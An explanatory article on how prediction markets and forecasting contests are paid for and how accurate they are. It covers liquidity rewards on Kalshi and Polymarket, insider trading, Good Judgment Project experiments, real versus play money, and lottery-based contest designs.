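Before fees, a market without a sponsor only moves money between traders, so it is unclear why they take part. An offer to sell you a contract for 60 cents suggests that the seller knows something you don't. According to a theorem summarised in *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010), rational, risk-neutral traders who start from the same beliefs will therefore not trade with one another in an unsubsidised market, however much their private information differs.

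Real markets are busy because not everyone fits that description. Some people bet for fun, some overrate themselves, and Hanson adds that some bet to show off their expertise. Economists use the term "noise traders" for people who trade for reasons other than information, and informed traders profit from their losses. An unsubsidised market therefore works best on questions that many people enjoy betting on.

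On other questions, the market may be too thin to produce a forecast. Hanson describes a case in which one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they know nothing. Nobody will bet against that person, so an order book can't elicit the information. An automated market maker can, because it trades with anybody. With only one trader, it works as an ordinary scoring rule.

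### What Kalshi and Polymarket pay for liquidity

Kalshi and Polymarket deal with thin markets by paying makers, the people who post offers for others to accept. More offers make a market more liquid, meaning that traders can buy or sell without moving the price much.

Kalshi's *Liquidity Incentive Program* pays rewards of $1 to $1,000 per market per day and is due to end on 1 January 2027. Once a second, Kalshi records the offers on the book and scores them by their size and their closeness to the best prices. A record counts only if it has enough offers on both the yes and no sides. If a market has a $100 reward, 80% of the records count, and a maker has a fifth of the total score, she earns $16, even if nobody accepts her offers. Kalshi also holds auctions, described in its *Liquidity Provider Program*, where makers name the smallest reward they would accept for keeping a given set of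 markets supplied with offers.

Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* work similarly, with offers recorded every minute. An offer s cents from the middle of the market earns ((v − s)/v)² points per contract, where v is the largest distance that qualifies. If v is 3 cents, an offer 1 cent away earns 0.44 points and one 2 cents away earns 0.11. Someone who posts offers on only one side gets a third of the points, or none if the price is below 10 cents or above 90. This reduction makes sense because someone who offers only to buy may just be betting. Polymarket also pays makers rebates from the fees it charges traders who accept their offers.

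In April 2026, Polymarket allocated over $5 million in rewards to sports and esports. Each Premier League football match received $10,000 and each Champions League quarter-final $24,000. Another programme, which has ended, put $1 million into cryptocurrency price markets lasting between five minutes and four hours.

Unlike these payments, Hanson's subsidy costs the sponsor money only if traders move the forecast towards what happened. A maker on Polymarket earns points for posting offers near the current price, even if that price is badly wrong. Some of the money still reaches informed traders, who get better prices when makers compete for the rewards. But the companies have spent heavily on questions that people like to bet on, such as where a cryptocurrency's price will be in five minutes, and few requesters need those forecasts. A requester with an obscure question would have to pay for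 liquidity separately.

### Waiting and bluffing

Hanson's rule makes honesty the best strategy for someone who trades once. A trader who can trade again later also has to consider that her first trade reveals what she knows to others.

*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) analyzes a market in which Alice can trade before and after Bob, who trades once. Bob trades honestly because he has only one chance. Alice can then infer what he knows and will trade honestly at her last opportunity, so the final price reflects everything the two of them know. The sponsor's expected payment is therefore the same whatever Alice does first, and she earns more when Bob earns less.

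If Alice and Bob are the two traders in the example, Alice should trade at once, because Bob earns 5 cents if she goes first and 7.6 cents if she holds back. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues proved that trading honestly and at once is the only equilibrium under the logarithmic rule when the traders' information is independent given the truth, as it is in this example.

But traders have a reason to wait if their information is worth more in combination. Suppose Alice and Bob each see one of two coins, which land heads 51% of the time, and the market is on whether the coins match. If Alice sees heads and trades honestly, the price goes to 51%. Bob can tell from the price what her coin shows, so he knows the answer and collects about 27 cents. If Alice waits, Bob moves the price by about a point and earns almost nothing, and she collects the 27 cents. When both can trade repeatedly, each of them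 wants the other to go first.

Alice could also bluff by selling when she should buy. If Bob believes her, he will push the price towards the wrong answer, and she can then trade against him at a very good price. Conitzer, the source of this example, adds that even honest traders fail if the coins are perfectly fair. Seeing one coin gives a trader no information about whether the two match, so the price stays at 50%, although together the traders know the answer.

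Chen and Waggoner proved that these cases are the two ends of a range. When pieces of information are substitutes, meaning that each is worth less to someone who has the other, traders reveal them as early as possible. When they are complements, meaning that each is worth more to someone who has the other, traders wait as long as they can to reveal them. For predicting rain, a barometer reading and a cloudy sky are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close and neither is very informative alone.

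Even a single expert may do better to keep quiet if she expects to learn more. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) gives an example in which an expert gets one clue on Sunday and another on Tuesday, while the public gets one on Monday. Each clue is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same unknown amount, so anyone who has seen one of each can work out the exact answer. If the expert publishes her first clue, there is a 50% chance that everyone will know the answer on Monday, and only a 25% chance that she will be the one to announce it on Tuesday. If she says nothing, her chance of announcing it on Tuesday is 75%.

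Ban proposes shrinking the scores over time, so that the expert loses money by waiting. He shows that a steep enough discount restores prompt, honest reporting under fairly mild conditions, except when the clues are perfectly related, as in his example. A simpler remedy is to pay everyone according to the final forecast. Nobody would then gain by misleading the others, but people who know nothing would also be paid.

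When a market rewards speed, traders competing to be first may spend more on getting information quickly than the speed is worth to anyone, as Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu (2020) point out in *Timely Information from Prediction Markets*.

All these results assume that traders know how their information fits together with other people's, which is hard to judge in a market with thousands of traders. Bluffing is probably a greater danger in a small company market, where colleagues know who has the sales figures, than in a large public one.

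### Money tied up for years

Traders pay for a contract now but collect any payout only once the outcome is known. Suppose nearly everyone is sure that an event three years away won't happen. A "no" contract will almost certainly pay $1 in three years, but if savings accounts pay 4% a year, it is worth only 89 cents today. Nobody has a financial reason to bid more, so the "yes" price can stay at 11 cents even though traders think the chance is close to zero.

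Polymarket responds by paying 4% a year on positions in certain long-term markets, which it says is meant to keep their prices accurate. It checks the value of each position hourly and pays daily from its own treasury. According to Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket's Long-Term Problem*, Kalshi pays 3.25% on all positions and on cash. At that rate, most of the distortion in the example disappears, and the yes price could stay at only about 2 cents.

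### Insiders

A sponsor who wants a good forecast should welcome insiders. Someone who already knows the answer doesn't need to be paid for research and can correct the price in one trade. Under Hanson's rule, they can't cost the sponsor more than b ln 2.

On a commercial order book, the insider's profit comes from other customers. Suppose a yes/no question has even odds, one trader in ten knows the answer, and the rest buy or sell at random. A market maker who sells yes contracts has to charge 55 cents to break even, because buyers are more likely to appear when the answer is yes. Similarly, she can pay only 45 cents to buy them. More insiders widen this gap and make everyone else less willing to trade. The insider's information may also belong to someone else, such as an employer or a government.

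Suspected cases of insider betting accumulated in 2026. In September, Tupikova (2026) reported in *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* that an employee of the accounting firm had allegedly bet on companies the firm audits. In October, Kalshi was looking into a handful of small bets that had correctly named Katie Zacharia as Trump's next press secretary, according to Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (2026). *Betting on politics* (Rowe, 2026) describes the problem as stretching from war planning to speech writing.

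Small bets like those on the press secretary weaken the argument for tolerating insiders. An insider who wants to avoid attention bets too little to move the price much, so the public learns almost nothing from the trade, but the traders on the other side still lose their money.

The platforms have an interest in stopping this, since customers who expect to lose to insiders will leave. *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading* (Hong, 2026) describes the company's efforts to prove that it polices its markets. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulator of futures markets, also oversees Kalshi. On 23 November 2026, the CFTC announced new reporting requirements for contracts on events (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). They apply from 29 January 2027 and, according to *CFTC Finalises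 Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026), require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities. Investigators could then check whether a suspicious bet relates to the bettor's job.

### Changing the price or the outcome

Some traders may want to change the forecast itself, as when a candidate's supporter buys contracts to make a campaign look healthier. With Hanson's market maker, moving an honest 50% forecast to 80% costs the manipulator 0.22b on average, and whoever moves it back expects to earn the same amount. That is 9 cents at the scale of the example and $223 if b is $1,000. A manipulator therefore pays other traders to correct the price, but in a small market the reward may be too low for anyone to notice. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues describe the evidence from order-book markets as mixed, with some studies finding that manipulation worked and others finding that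 it didn't.

Traders can also change the outcome. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, ended the company's October 2025 earnings call by reading out several words that people had bet he would or wouldn't say. Little was at stake, but the same could happen with any event that a few people control.

*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) models two people who trade in turn and then vote on the result. If the second person is unlikely to trade, the first sets a price that reflects how she expects the vote to go. If the second is likely to trade, the first moves the price to a level that doesn't depend on her private information, and the two effectively coordinate their votes to profit from that price. The price then contains almost no information about what either of them knew. Requesters should therefore be wary of markets on decisions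 that the traders will make.

The CFTC can rule out some of these questions. According to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026), it approved a rule on 4 December 2026 on how it decides whether contracts about certain listed activities are against the public interest. The list has included war, terrorism and assassination, where a bet could reward someone for causing harm.

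Exchanges may also have a stake in prices. Yang, in *Why Regulators Are Scrutinizing Prediction Markets' Trading Arms*, reports on companies that run a market and also trade through a related business. A trading arm can supply offers when nobody else will, but it profits when customers lose, and the exchange decides who receives the liquidity rewards. The CFTC issued guidance on these rewards in August 2026. Exchanges must minimise conflicts of interest, particularly when the market makers are their own affiliates, according to Willkie's *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (2026). Kalshi bars its affiliates and employees from its main reward programme.

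## Experiments on markets, polls and money in forecasting

A prediction market rewards people for being right, attracts those who think they know something, and combines their knowledge into one number. If its forecasts are good, any of these features could be the reason, and a requester might get the same quality for less money by copying only the feature responsible. The main alternative is a prediction poll, in which organisers score forecasters on the probabilities they state and combine those probabilities with a formula.

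The best evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, held from 2011 to 2015. One entrant, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree and asked them about world events, such as whether North Korea would attempt to launch a multistage rocket by a certain date. It randomly assigned most of them to different forecasting methods, so that better forecasters could not skew the comparison by choosing the same method.

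### Markets against polls

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) covers more than 2,400 volunteer forecasters and 261 events over two seasons. Some forecasters traded in a prediction market with an order book and competed on earnings. Others stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and competed on accuracy.

Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then adjusted the result. The polls were furthest ahead at the start of long questions. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the comparison left out the project's "superforecasters", the top 2% of each season, whom the project had moved to a separate group.

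A simple average of forecasts ignores much of what a crowd knows, because it gives a forecast from two months ago the same weight as one from this morning, and a poor forecaster the same weight as a good one. A market partly corrects for both, because the latest trade sets the price and people who have been right before have more money to bet.

The final adjustment is needed because averages are too cautious. If two people like the example worker each come away 80% sure of yes, their average is 80%, but two independent looks that agree justify 94%, the price the second trader set in the earlier market example. The project moved its averages away from 50% with the formula

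pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

where p is the average and a is a number above 1. With a = 2, an average of 80% becomes 94%, exactly the right correction for these two workers. Real forecasters read much of the same news, so the right value of a depends on how much their information overlaps. The project estimated it from earlier seasons.

### Asking traders what they believe

Market traders could see the price, which gave them some information about other people's opinions that poll forecasters didn't have. In its third season, the Good Judgment Project removed this difference by asking 535 traders to state a probability with every order. The same people, with the same information, therefore produced both a market price and a set of stated probabilities on 113 yes/no questions.

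The table shows the Brier score for each method. The project added the squared errors for yes and for no, so its scores run from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. Each row from the third onwards adds a step to the method in the row above.

| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Simple average of stated probabilities | 0.283 |
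| Using only the most recent 20% | 0.249 |
| Giving more weight to people with good records | 0.217 |
| Moving the result away from 50% | 0.210 |

The difference between the market price and the last row is small enough to be chance. It is like the difference between giving the right answer a probability of 66.3% and giving it 67.6%. Averaging the price with the combined probabilities did better than the price alone on 85% of the questions, and the overall improvement was very unlikely to be luck.

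So the traders knew things that weren't reflected in their trades. Their stated probabilities helped most when the outcome was months away or when the gap between the prices people offered to buy and sell at was wide. Just before the outcome, the market price was better than the stated probabilities. The researchers suspected that the extra information came from people whose offers nobody had accepted, since those offers don't move the price, but including those people's probabilities didn't improve the forecasts.

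Supporters of prediction markets can reply that play money is not a fair test. Each trader in the project's markets started with $10,000 in play money, and their real pay didn't depend on how well they traded. Real money gives people a reason to bet heavily when they are sure and to stay out when they aren't. Because play money was limited, traders may also have saved it for questions that would be settled soon, which would help explain why the market did badly early on in questions that ran for a long time.

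This is a good reason not to assume that polls would beat Polymarket. It matters less to a requester choosing between a poll and a play-money market for a few hundred volunteers. The poll forecasters weren't paid for accuracy either, so the experiment compared two ways of using much the same crowd.

### Choosing the forecasters

The Good Judgment Project could also compare how methods worked with different groups of forecasters. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) analysed the project's fourth season, when there were enough superforecasters to put some in a market and others in team polls. The market used Hanson's automated market maker instead of an order book. The study covered 136 questions, and the poll scores below include the weighting and adjustment.

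| Method | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team polls | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

Choosing the forecasters reduced the error by about 21%. Polls were slightly better than markets in both columns, but the difference could be due to chance. When the researchers adjusted the superforecasters' market prices away from 50%, as they had adjusted the polls, the market's score improved to 0.161, almost as good as the polls'.

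The superforecasters were so much better than ordinary forecasters that the formula for combining their answers made little difference. A simple average of their poll forecasts scored 0.166, better than the best formula applied to three times as many ordinary forecasters. When Atanasov and colleagues used only two of the ten superforecaster teams, or 24 to 28 people, the average score was 0.176, still better than the ordinary crowd's 0.203.

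The market maker may explain why the market did better here than in the 2017 comparison. In the third season, the project randomly assigned more than 1,300 traders to an order book or an automated market maker. Across 147 questions, the automated market scored 0.211 and the order book 0.245. Most of the difference seems to come from questions with few traders and from the early part of each question. Hanson designed his market maker for such thin markets.

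Superforecasters differed from ordinary forecasters in more than talent. They weren't randomly assigned to a market or a poll, as ordinary forecasters were, and most of those with a choice stayed in the polls they knew. They also met at workshops and had a title to live up to. On average, they answered more than 70% of the questions and made over five forecasts on each, so some of their advantage may come from working harder. Their results show what a requester can get by finding good forecasters and keeping them interested, but not how much of their advantage comes from skill.

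Polls also identify skilled forecasters more reliably than markets do. Atanasov and colleagues found that ordinary forecasters' rankings from one season to the next had a correlation of 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets, where one large bet can decide a trader's total. But traders who had reached the top 2% did as well in the superforecasters' polls as people who had reached it through polls.

### Real money against play money

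Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, give reasons why real money might or might not help. Real money motivates research and lets people bet more when they are more confident. But wealthy people can move a real-money price whether or not they forecast well, while people in a play-money market can become rich only by having been right before.

They tested this on 208 professional American football games in 2003, using the last price before noon on game day from TradeSports, a real-money exchange in Ireland, and NewsFutures, a play-money site run by Servan-Schreiber. On average, TradeSports gave the losing team a 43.9% chance of winning and NewsFutures gave it 43.6%.

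The researchers also entered the NewsFutures and TradeSports prices in an online contest that scored 1,947 people with the quadratic rule. After 14 weeks, NewsFutures ranked 11th and TradeSports 12th. The average of the contestants' forecasts would have ranked 39th, ahead of almost all the individual contestants.

The effect of money is hard to detect in football, though. Fans follow team news for pleasure, and newspapers and television discuss every game, so a trader who does more research will discover little. Goel, Reeves and colleagues compared betting markets with opinion polls on thousands of games in *Prediction Without Markets* and found that the markets were only slightly better. Simple statistical models with two or three inputs came close to both. If such different methods produce nearly the same forecasts, changing what traders are paid in is unlikely to make much difference.

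When researchers compared the two kinds of market again on a wider range of questions, real-money markets were significantly more accurate on events outside sport. But comparing two websites also means comparing two groups of people. Deimer and Poblete (2010), in *Real-Money Vs. Play-Money Forecasting Accuracy In Online Prediction Markets*, avoided this problem by studying iPredict, a site that offered both kinds of contract. On the same events, the real-money contracts were significantly more accurate. When they ignored the differences between events, play money was slightly ahead, but the gap could be chance. *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets* (2012) reports no significant difference between real-money and play-money forecasts of ticket sales, but it covered only 19 films and could have missed a moderate difference.

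Servan-Schreiber now runs Hypermind, a play-money market that pays out $5,000 a year in prizes, shared in proportion to traders' profits. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (2026), he compares Hypermind's forecasts of Brexit, Donald Trump's nomination and election, and Emmanuel Macron's election with those of two real-money markets. Hypermind was 16% more accurate than PredictIt, an American exchange that limits each trader's stake, and 17% more accurate than Betfair, a British exchange that doesn't. Four political events chosen by the winning market's owner aren't strong evidence that play money is better, but they make it hard to argue that a market can't work without large stakes.

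The evidence fits the view that real money matters most when people have to search for the information. None of these comparisons tested that directly, and none randomly assigned traders to real or play money, the way the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned forecasters to markets or polls.

### Evidence from Kalshi and Polymarket

The large real-money exchanges have far more traders than any of these experiments. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) compared them with poll-based forecasting models in the 2024 American election. It used the version of the Brier score that counts the squared error once, so lower is better and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. On the presidential race, four markets without tight limits on stakes, including Kalshi, scored between 0.166 and 0.185, while three poll-based models scored between 0.241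 and 0.252. PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219.

These are scores for a single event on many days. They are roughly what a forecaster would get by giving Trump a 57% to 59% chance throughout, while the models were close to 50%. If Kamala Harris had won, the models would have scored better. Kalshi also beat the models in all seven battleground states, but Trump won all of them, so this mostly counts the same success again.

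Results were mixed in the other races, which are a broader test. Kalshi was more accurate than two of the models across 19 Senate races, though someone betting on the models' forecasts against Kalshi's prices would have roughly broken even. In 24 House districts, where Kalshi opened its contracts only six days before the election and took less than $250,000 in total, the FiveThirtyEight model scored 0.192 and Kalshi 0.241. Even an exchange with hundreds of millions of dollars in trades can have thin markets on particular questions.

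Crane and Strumpf used Kalshi data on individual trades to study who set the prices. The traders were unlike the electorate, as 86% were male and half were under 30. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Harris and had the worst returns. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the money, and the side they took was unrelated to how their home areas voted. Crane and Strumpf conclude that the market was accurate because of its financial incentives rather than the diversity of its traders.

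Their data support the claim that a market can forecast well without a representative crowd. They don't isolate the effect of incentives, because frequent traders probably differ from casual ones in skill and experience as well as in how much they have at stake. Money may improve a market mainly by attracting good forecasters and giving them more influence, rather than by making individuals think harder. PredictIt's weaker score fits the idea that its limit prevented this, but that score comes from only one race.

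### Interest-rate decisions

Central banks announce their decisions on known dates, so they offer a steady supply of comparable questions. Fortune (2026) reports that economists found the outcome Kalshi's traders thought most likely the day before a Federal Reserve meeting was right every time from 2022 to mid-2025. This was a significant improvement on forecasts from interest-rate futures, which are contracts that financial firms use to bet on or insure against rate changes.

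*Prediction Markets vs Futures Markets* compares daily probabilities from Polymarket and futures over 26 meetings from February 2023 to March 2026. The average gap was small and could not be distinguished from zero. However, the decision is often easy to predict by the day before a meeting.

Superforecasters seem to have done better than Polymarket at longer range. Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compared them on 25 meetings of the American, European, British and Japanese central banks. With each meeting counted equally, the superforecasters scored 0.102 and Polymarket 0.126, where lower is better. The superforecasters were more accurate on 76% of the 1,756 days, but forecasts for the same meeting on successive days are hardly independent, so the evidence consists of 25 decisions. Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which sells the superforecasters' predictions.

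Aaron Brown analyzed the same forecasts in a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives. Betting a dollar on the superforecasters' side whenever they disagreed with Polymarket would have made a profit of $477 on 6,393 bets, a return of 7.5%. Brown also found that a mix of 60% superforecasters and 40% Polymarket was more accurate than either alone. He chose those weights after seeing the outcomes, so the mix was bound to do at least as well as the better of the two. But the large weight on Polymarket suggests that its prices contained information the superforecasters had missed. Similarly, in the Good Judgment Project, the traders' stated probabilities contained information missing from the market price.

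*Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (2026), by Federal Reserve researchers, describes prediction market prices as a continuously updated measure of expectations that shows the whole range of outcomes traders consider possible. These prices can show how opinion changed in the hour after a speech, which a survey of economists every few weeks can't.

### Weather and war

Public forecasts of tomorrow's temperature are also hard for markets to beat. Kalshi sells contracts on ranges such as 82–83°F, and their prices together give a probability for each range. According to *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026), Kalshi's forecast still had 11% less error than the official guidance when the last update came out on the morning of the day being forecast. The gap was largest in cities such as Chicago in winter, when forecasters have to judge the arrival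 of a cold front. Traders can read the official guidance before they bet, so the market's advantage measures what they add to it. The money at stake can also encourage tampering, and Servan-Schreiber lists manipulated temperature readings among the recent scandals around the exchanges.

Polymarket's prices have been much less useful as warnings of war. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) used all 1.24 billion trades on the exchange up to September 2026 and identified 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that had happened. The day before the first report of each event, the price was on the right side of 50% for only 56% of them, whereas it was on the right side for all 51 central-bank decisions.

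This is very different from the 90.4% accuracy that Polymarket reported for prices a month before its markets closed. That figure includes events that didn't happen, and 74% of Polymarket's settled yes/no questions ended in no, so someone who always answered no would have been right 74% of the time. A week before the United States struck Iran in February 2026, Polymarket had 25 open contracts on whether a strike would happen by various dates. Seven had deadlines that passed before the strike, and all seven were priced below 50%. Of the 18 that paid out, only eight were priced above 50%.

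A price below 50% can be right even for an event that happened. If ten events each have a 30% chance, about three will happen, and 30 cents was the right price for all ten. Fan and colleagues therefore also scored the prices as probabilities, separating whether an event would happen from when. Only about an eighth of the information in the prices was about timing. A week before the strike, traders put the chance of one by the end of the year at 75%, but by the end of February, when it came, at only 20%.

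### What forecasting tournaments pay for

The Good Judgment Project gave a gift certificate to everyone who made at least 25 forecasts in a season. The certificate was worth $150 in the first season and $250 in the others, and people who came back for another season got $100 more. Its value did not depend on accuracy, and forecasters could stop after 25 forecasts without losing any of it.

If people paid this way had reasoned like the example worker, they would have made 25 careless forecasts and left. The superforecasters made nearly 500 each in the fourth season, or about 73 cents a forecast on a $350 certificate. They were unusual people who had spent about three hours on tests and training before their first forecast. They also had other reasons to be accurate. The project published a list of the 50 best forecasters in each group and invited the top 2% to become superforecasters, with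 paid travel to workshops. Because the ranking covered more than a hundred questions, reckless forecasts were less likely to win by luck.

Paying for accuracy directly would have been expensive. Under the quadratic rule without charges, at a scale of $1 a question, someone as accurate as the superforecasters' polls would have earned roughly 92 cents a question, and someone as accurate as the ordinary polls roughly 90 cents. Over the season's 136 questions, the better forecaster would have made only about $3 more. To make the difference worth $250, the project would have needed a scale of about $78 and would have paid the better forecaster about $9,800. Someone who answered 50% to every question would have earned about $8,000 at that scale.

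Once the project had found its best forecasters, using them was much cheaper than using ordinary ones. If everyone in the team polls qualified for a certificate, the 139 superforecasters cost about $360 a question and the 430 ordinary forecasters at least $790. The $360 excludes the superforecasters' workshops and the earlier seasons, in which the project had to test thousands of people to find them. A requester with only a few questions couldn't spread that cost, and would do better to hire forecasters who already have a track record.

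Hypermind pays even less for each forecast. If its prizes have been $5,000 every year since it opened in 2014, they come to about 6 cents for each of its nearly one million trades. It also ran a poll on infectious diseases for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in which 500 health professionals took part for a few thousand dollars in total prizes. These sums are enough because participants enjoy forecasting or care about the subject. A requester who needs forecasts on something dull may have to pay people for their time, as labelling companies do.

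## Contests and rewards for rare correct answers

Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, ranks its entrants and rewards the best, as the Good Judgment Project does. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues explain in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) that one big prize attracts more attention than many small payments and leaves the sponsor with fewer payments to process. They doubt that Netflix's contest to predict film ratings would have made as much news without its $1 million prize.

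A forecaster who wants to finish first must outscore everyone else, and the report most likely to do that is often different from the one with the highest average score. A prize for the best score can therefore give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs, even when the scoring rule is strictly proper.

### How a first prize rewards exaggeration

Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 60% chance, and the one with the highest quadratic score wins a prize, with ties broken at random. If they all report 60%, each has a 10% chance of the prize. If one reports 61% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which raises her chance to 60%. The change lowers her expected quadratic score by a ten-thousandth of the scale.

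The others can reason in the same way, so the reports climb. Once nearly everyone says 100%, a forecaster does better by saying 0%, since she wins alone if the event doesn't happen. When six people say 100% and four say 0%, each has a 10% chance of winning, and nobody gains by changing her report. Anyone who still said 60% would never win, because somebody else's report is always exactly right.

The average of those ten reports is still 60%, so a sponsor who wants only an average loses nothing here. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones, because exaggeration makes up for simple averages usually being too cautious. But a sponsor who wants to know how sure each person is, or whom to hire, learns very little from ten reports of 0% or 100%.

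A contest can also leave the best forecaster with no chance of winning. In *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) give the example of an event whose true probability is 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice can win only by saying more than 90% or less than 10%.

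Some contestants choose their entries to maximize their chance of winning a prize. Andrew Landgraf won Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games, in which the top five entries won prizes. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. Modelling his competitors did nothing to improve the forecasts of the games.

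A contest that chooses its winner without any element of chance can't always give forecasters a reason to report their true probabilities. On a single yes/no question, once the other reports are in, a forecaster's report can have only four results: she wins whatever happens, she never wins, she wins on a yes, or she wins on a no. She could report infinitely many probabilities, so many of them must have the same result, and she has no reason to choose her true probability over the others that share its result. Witkowski and colleagues therefore choose the winner partly by chance.

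### A lottery for every question

Their method is called ELF, short for Event Lotteries Forecasting. With n forecasters and one question, each forecaster's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the average score of the others),

where the scores come from a strictly proper rule and lie between 0 and 1. Her report changes only her own score, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her expected score, which means reporting what she believes. In the example with ten forecasters, someone who says 100% while the others say 60% has an 11.6% chance of the prize if the event happens and a 3.6% chance if it doesn't. On average her chance falls from 10% to 8.4%. The lottery also makes her attitude to risk irrelevant, as it does under the binarized scoring rule.

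The subtraction matters because if the sponsor instead divided each score by the total of all the scores, the value of a point would depend on how well the others did. Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which a forecaster believes an event has a 50% chance and her only rival always says 100%. Under division, she has a 71% chance of winning if she honestly says 50% and a 74% chance if she says 80%.

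With one question, ELF does little to identify the best forecaster. Even if she is exactly right and everyone else is completely wrong, her chance of winning is only 2/n, or 20% among ten people. Witkowski and colleagues therefore hold a separate lottery for each question, award one point to its winner, and give the prize to whoever has the most points. Honesty remains the best strategy as long as the forecasters believe that learning about one question would not help them predict the others. If the questions are in fact independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. Fifty questions about the same election would not be independent, because one surprise could decide them all.

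The main weakness of this method is the number of questions it needs. Suppose one of ten forecasters scores 0.1 higher on average than the other nine, who are equally good. She has an 11% chance of winning each point, and each of the others has a 9.9% chance. After 100 questions, she finishes first only about 16% of the time, because luck in the lotteries outweighs this difference. After 10,000 questions, she finishes first well over 90% of the time.

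Larger contests need more questions. To be 95% sure that the winner of a 100-person contest has an average quadratic score within 0.1 of the best, the formula in the original proof requires about 18 million independent questions. A tighter formula from Frongillo and colleagues requires about 440,000. If everyone reported honestly anyway, choosing the highest score would require about 1,500. These are worst-case guarantees, so a typical contest could manage with fewer. But a gap of 0.1 is very large. On the same scale, the superforecasters' polls beat the ordinary polls by about 0.024, and detecting smaller gaps takes many more questions.

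Frongillo and colleagues therefore stopped requiring exact honesty from forecasters. They borrowed a method from machine learning in which the chance of winning depends on total scores but no single report can change it much. Any report more than a small distance from a forecaster's true belief is then worse for her than some other report, whatever the other forecasters do. The number of questions needed grows no faster than it would if everyone were honest, so this is the more practical design for a contest with a few thousand questions, such as the basketball one, which had 442 entrants and the equivalent of 2,278 yes/no questions.

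Play-money markets that award prizes to the richest traders also give a trader in tenth place a reason to gamble. Witkowski and colleagues point out that the organiser can instead draw one winner at random, with each trader's chance proportional to her balance. A trader then does best by maximising her expected balance.

### Paying labellers by rank

A requester who buys labels can also pay by rank. In the simplest contest, two people like the example worker answer the same question for one prize. If only one is right, that worker wins. Otherwise, the winner is chosen by coin flip. Against a careful rival, a worker wins 50% of the time by looking carefully and 35% of the time by guessing. Looking carefully therefore adds 15 percentage points to the chance of winning, so the prize must be 33.3 cents to cover the 5 cents of effort. That comes to 16.7 cents per answer.

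This is more than the 13.3 cents that an ordinary bonus costs, because the requester pays the prize even when both workers are wrong. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) analyses a contest that guards against this. Two reviewers check the same item for a base payment, and the one with the higher validated score gets a bonus only if that score clears a minimum. If the requester in the example keeps the prize when both workers are wrong, the prize must be 27.8 cents, and the average cost falls to 13.3 cents per answer, the same as with an ordinary bonus.

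Contests become cheaper when they cover many questions. Suppose the two workers each answer 20 questions, and the one with more right answers wins. A worker who guesses on every question beats a careful rival only about 2% of the time, so a prize of $2.09 is enough to cover $1 worth of effort.

| Payment rule | Prize or bonus | Average cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for each correct answer | 16.7 cents | 13.3 cents |
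| Prize for the better of two, one question | 33.3 cents | 16.7 cents |
| The same, but no prize if both are wrong | 27.8 cents | 13.3 cents |
| Prize for the better of two, 20 questions | $2.09 | 5.2 cents |
| Bonus for at least 16 right out of 20 | $1.60 | 5.0 cents |

The contest costs about as much as the batch standard in the last row, but the requester needs to know less. If the pictures are harder than expected and careful workers get only 75% right, the bonus for 16 correct answers has to rise from $1.60 to $2.45, because careful workers often miss the target. The prize for the better of two only has to rise from $2.09 to $2.22, since the rival finds the pictures harder too. The advantage disappears if one worker is known to be much better, because the weaker one may give up and the stronger one can win without much care.

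*High-Effort Crowds* (Zhang and Schoenebeck, 2023) studies contests among many workers who can choose any level of effort, such as reading only the first sentence of each tweet they label. It shows why paying in proportion to a score is expensive under limited liability, where the requester can't charge workers. Suppose full effort costs a worker $10 and earns an average score of 10, while 90% effort costs $9 and earns 9.9. The requester must pay $10 per point, or $100 per worker, to make the last tenth of the effort worthwhile. As with scoring rules, subtracting a constant could bring this down to $10, but workers with low scores would then owe money. Rank payments depend only on the order of the scores, so they can reward a small difference without paying for the whole score.

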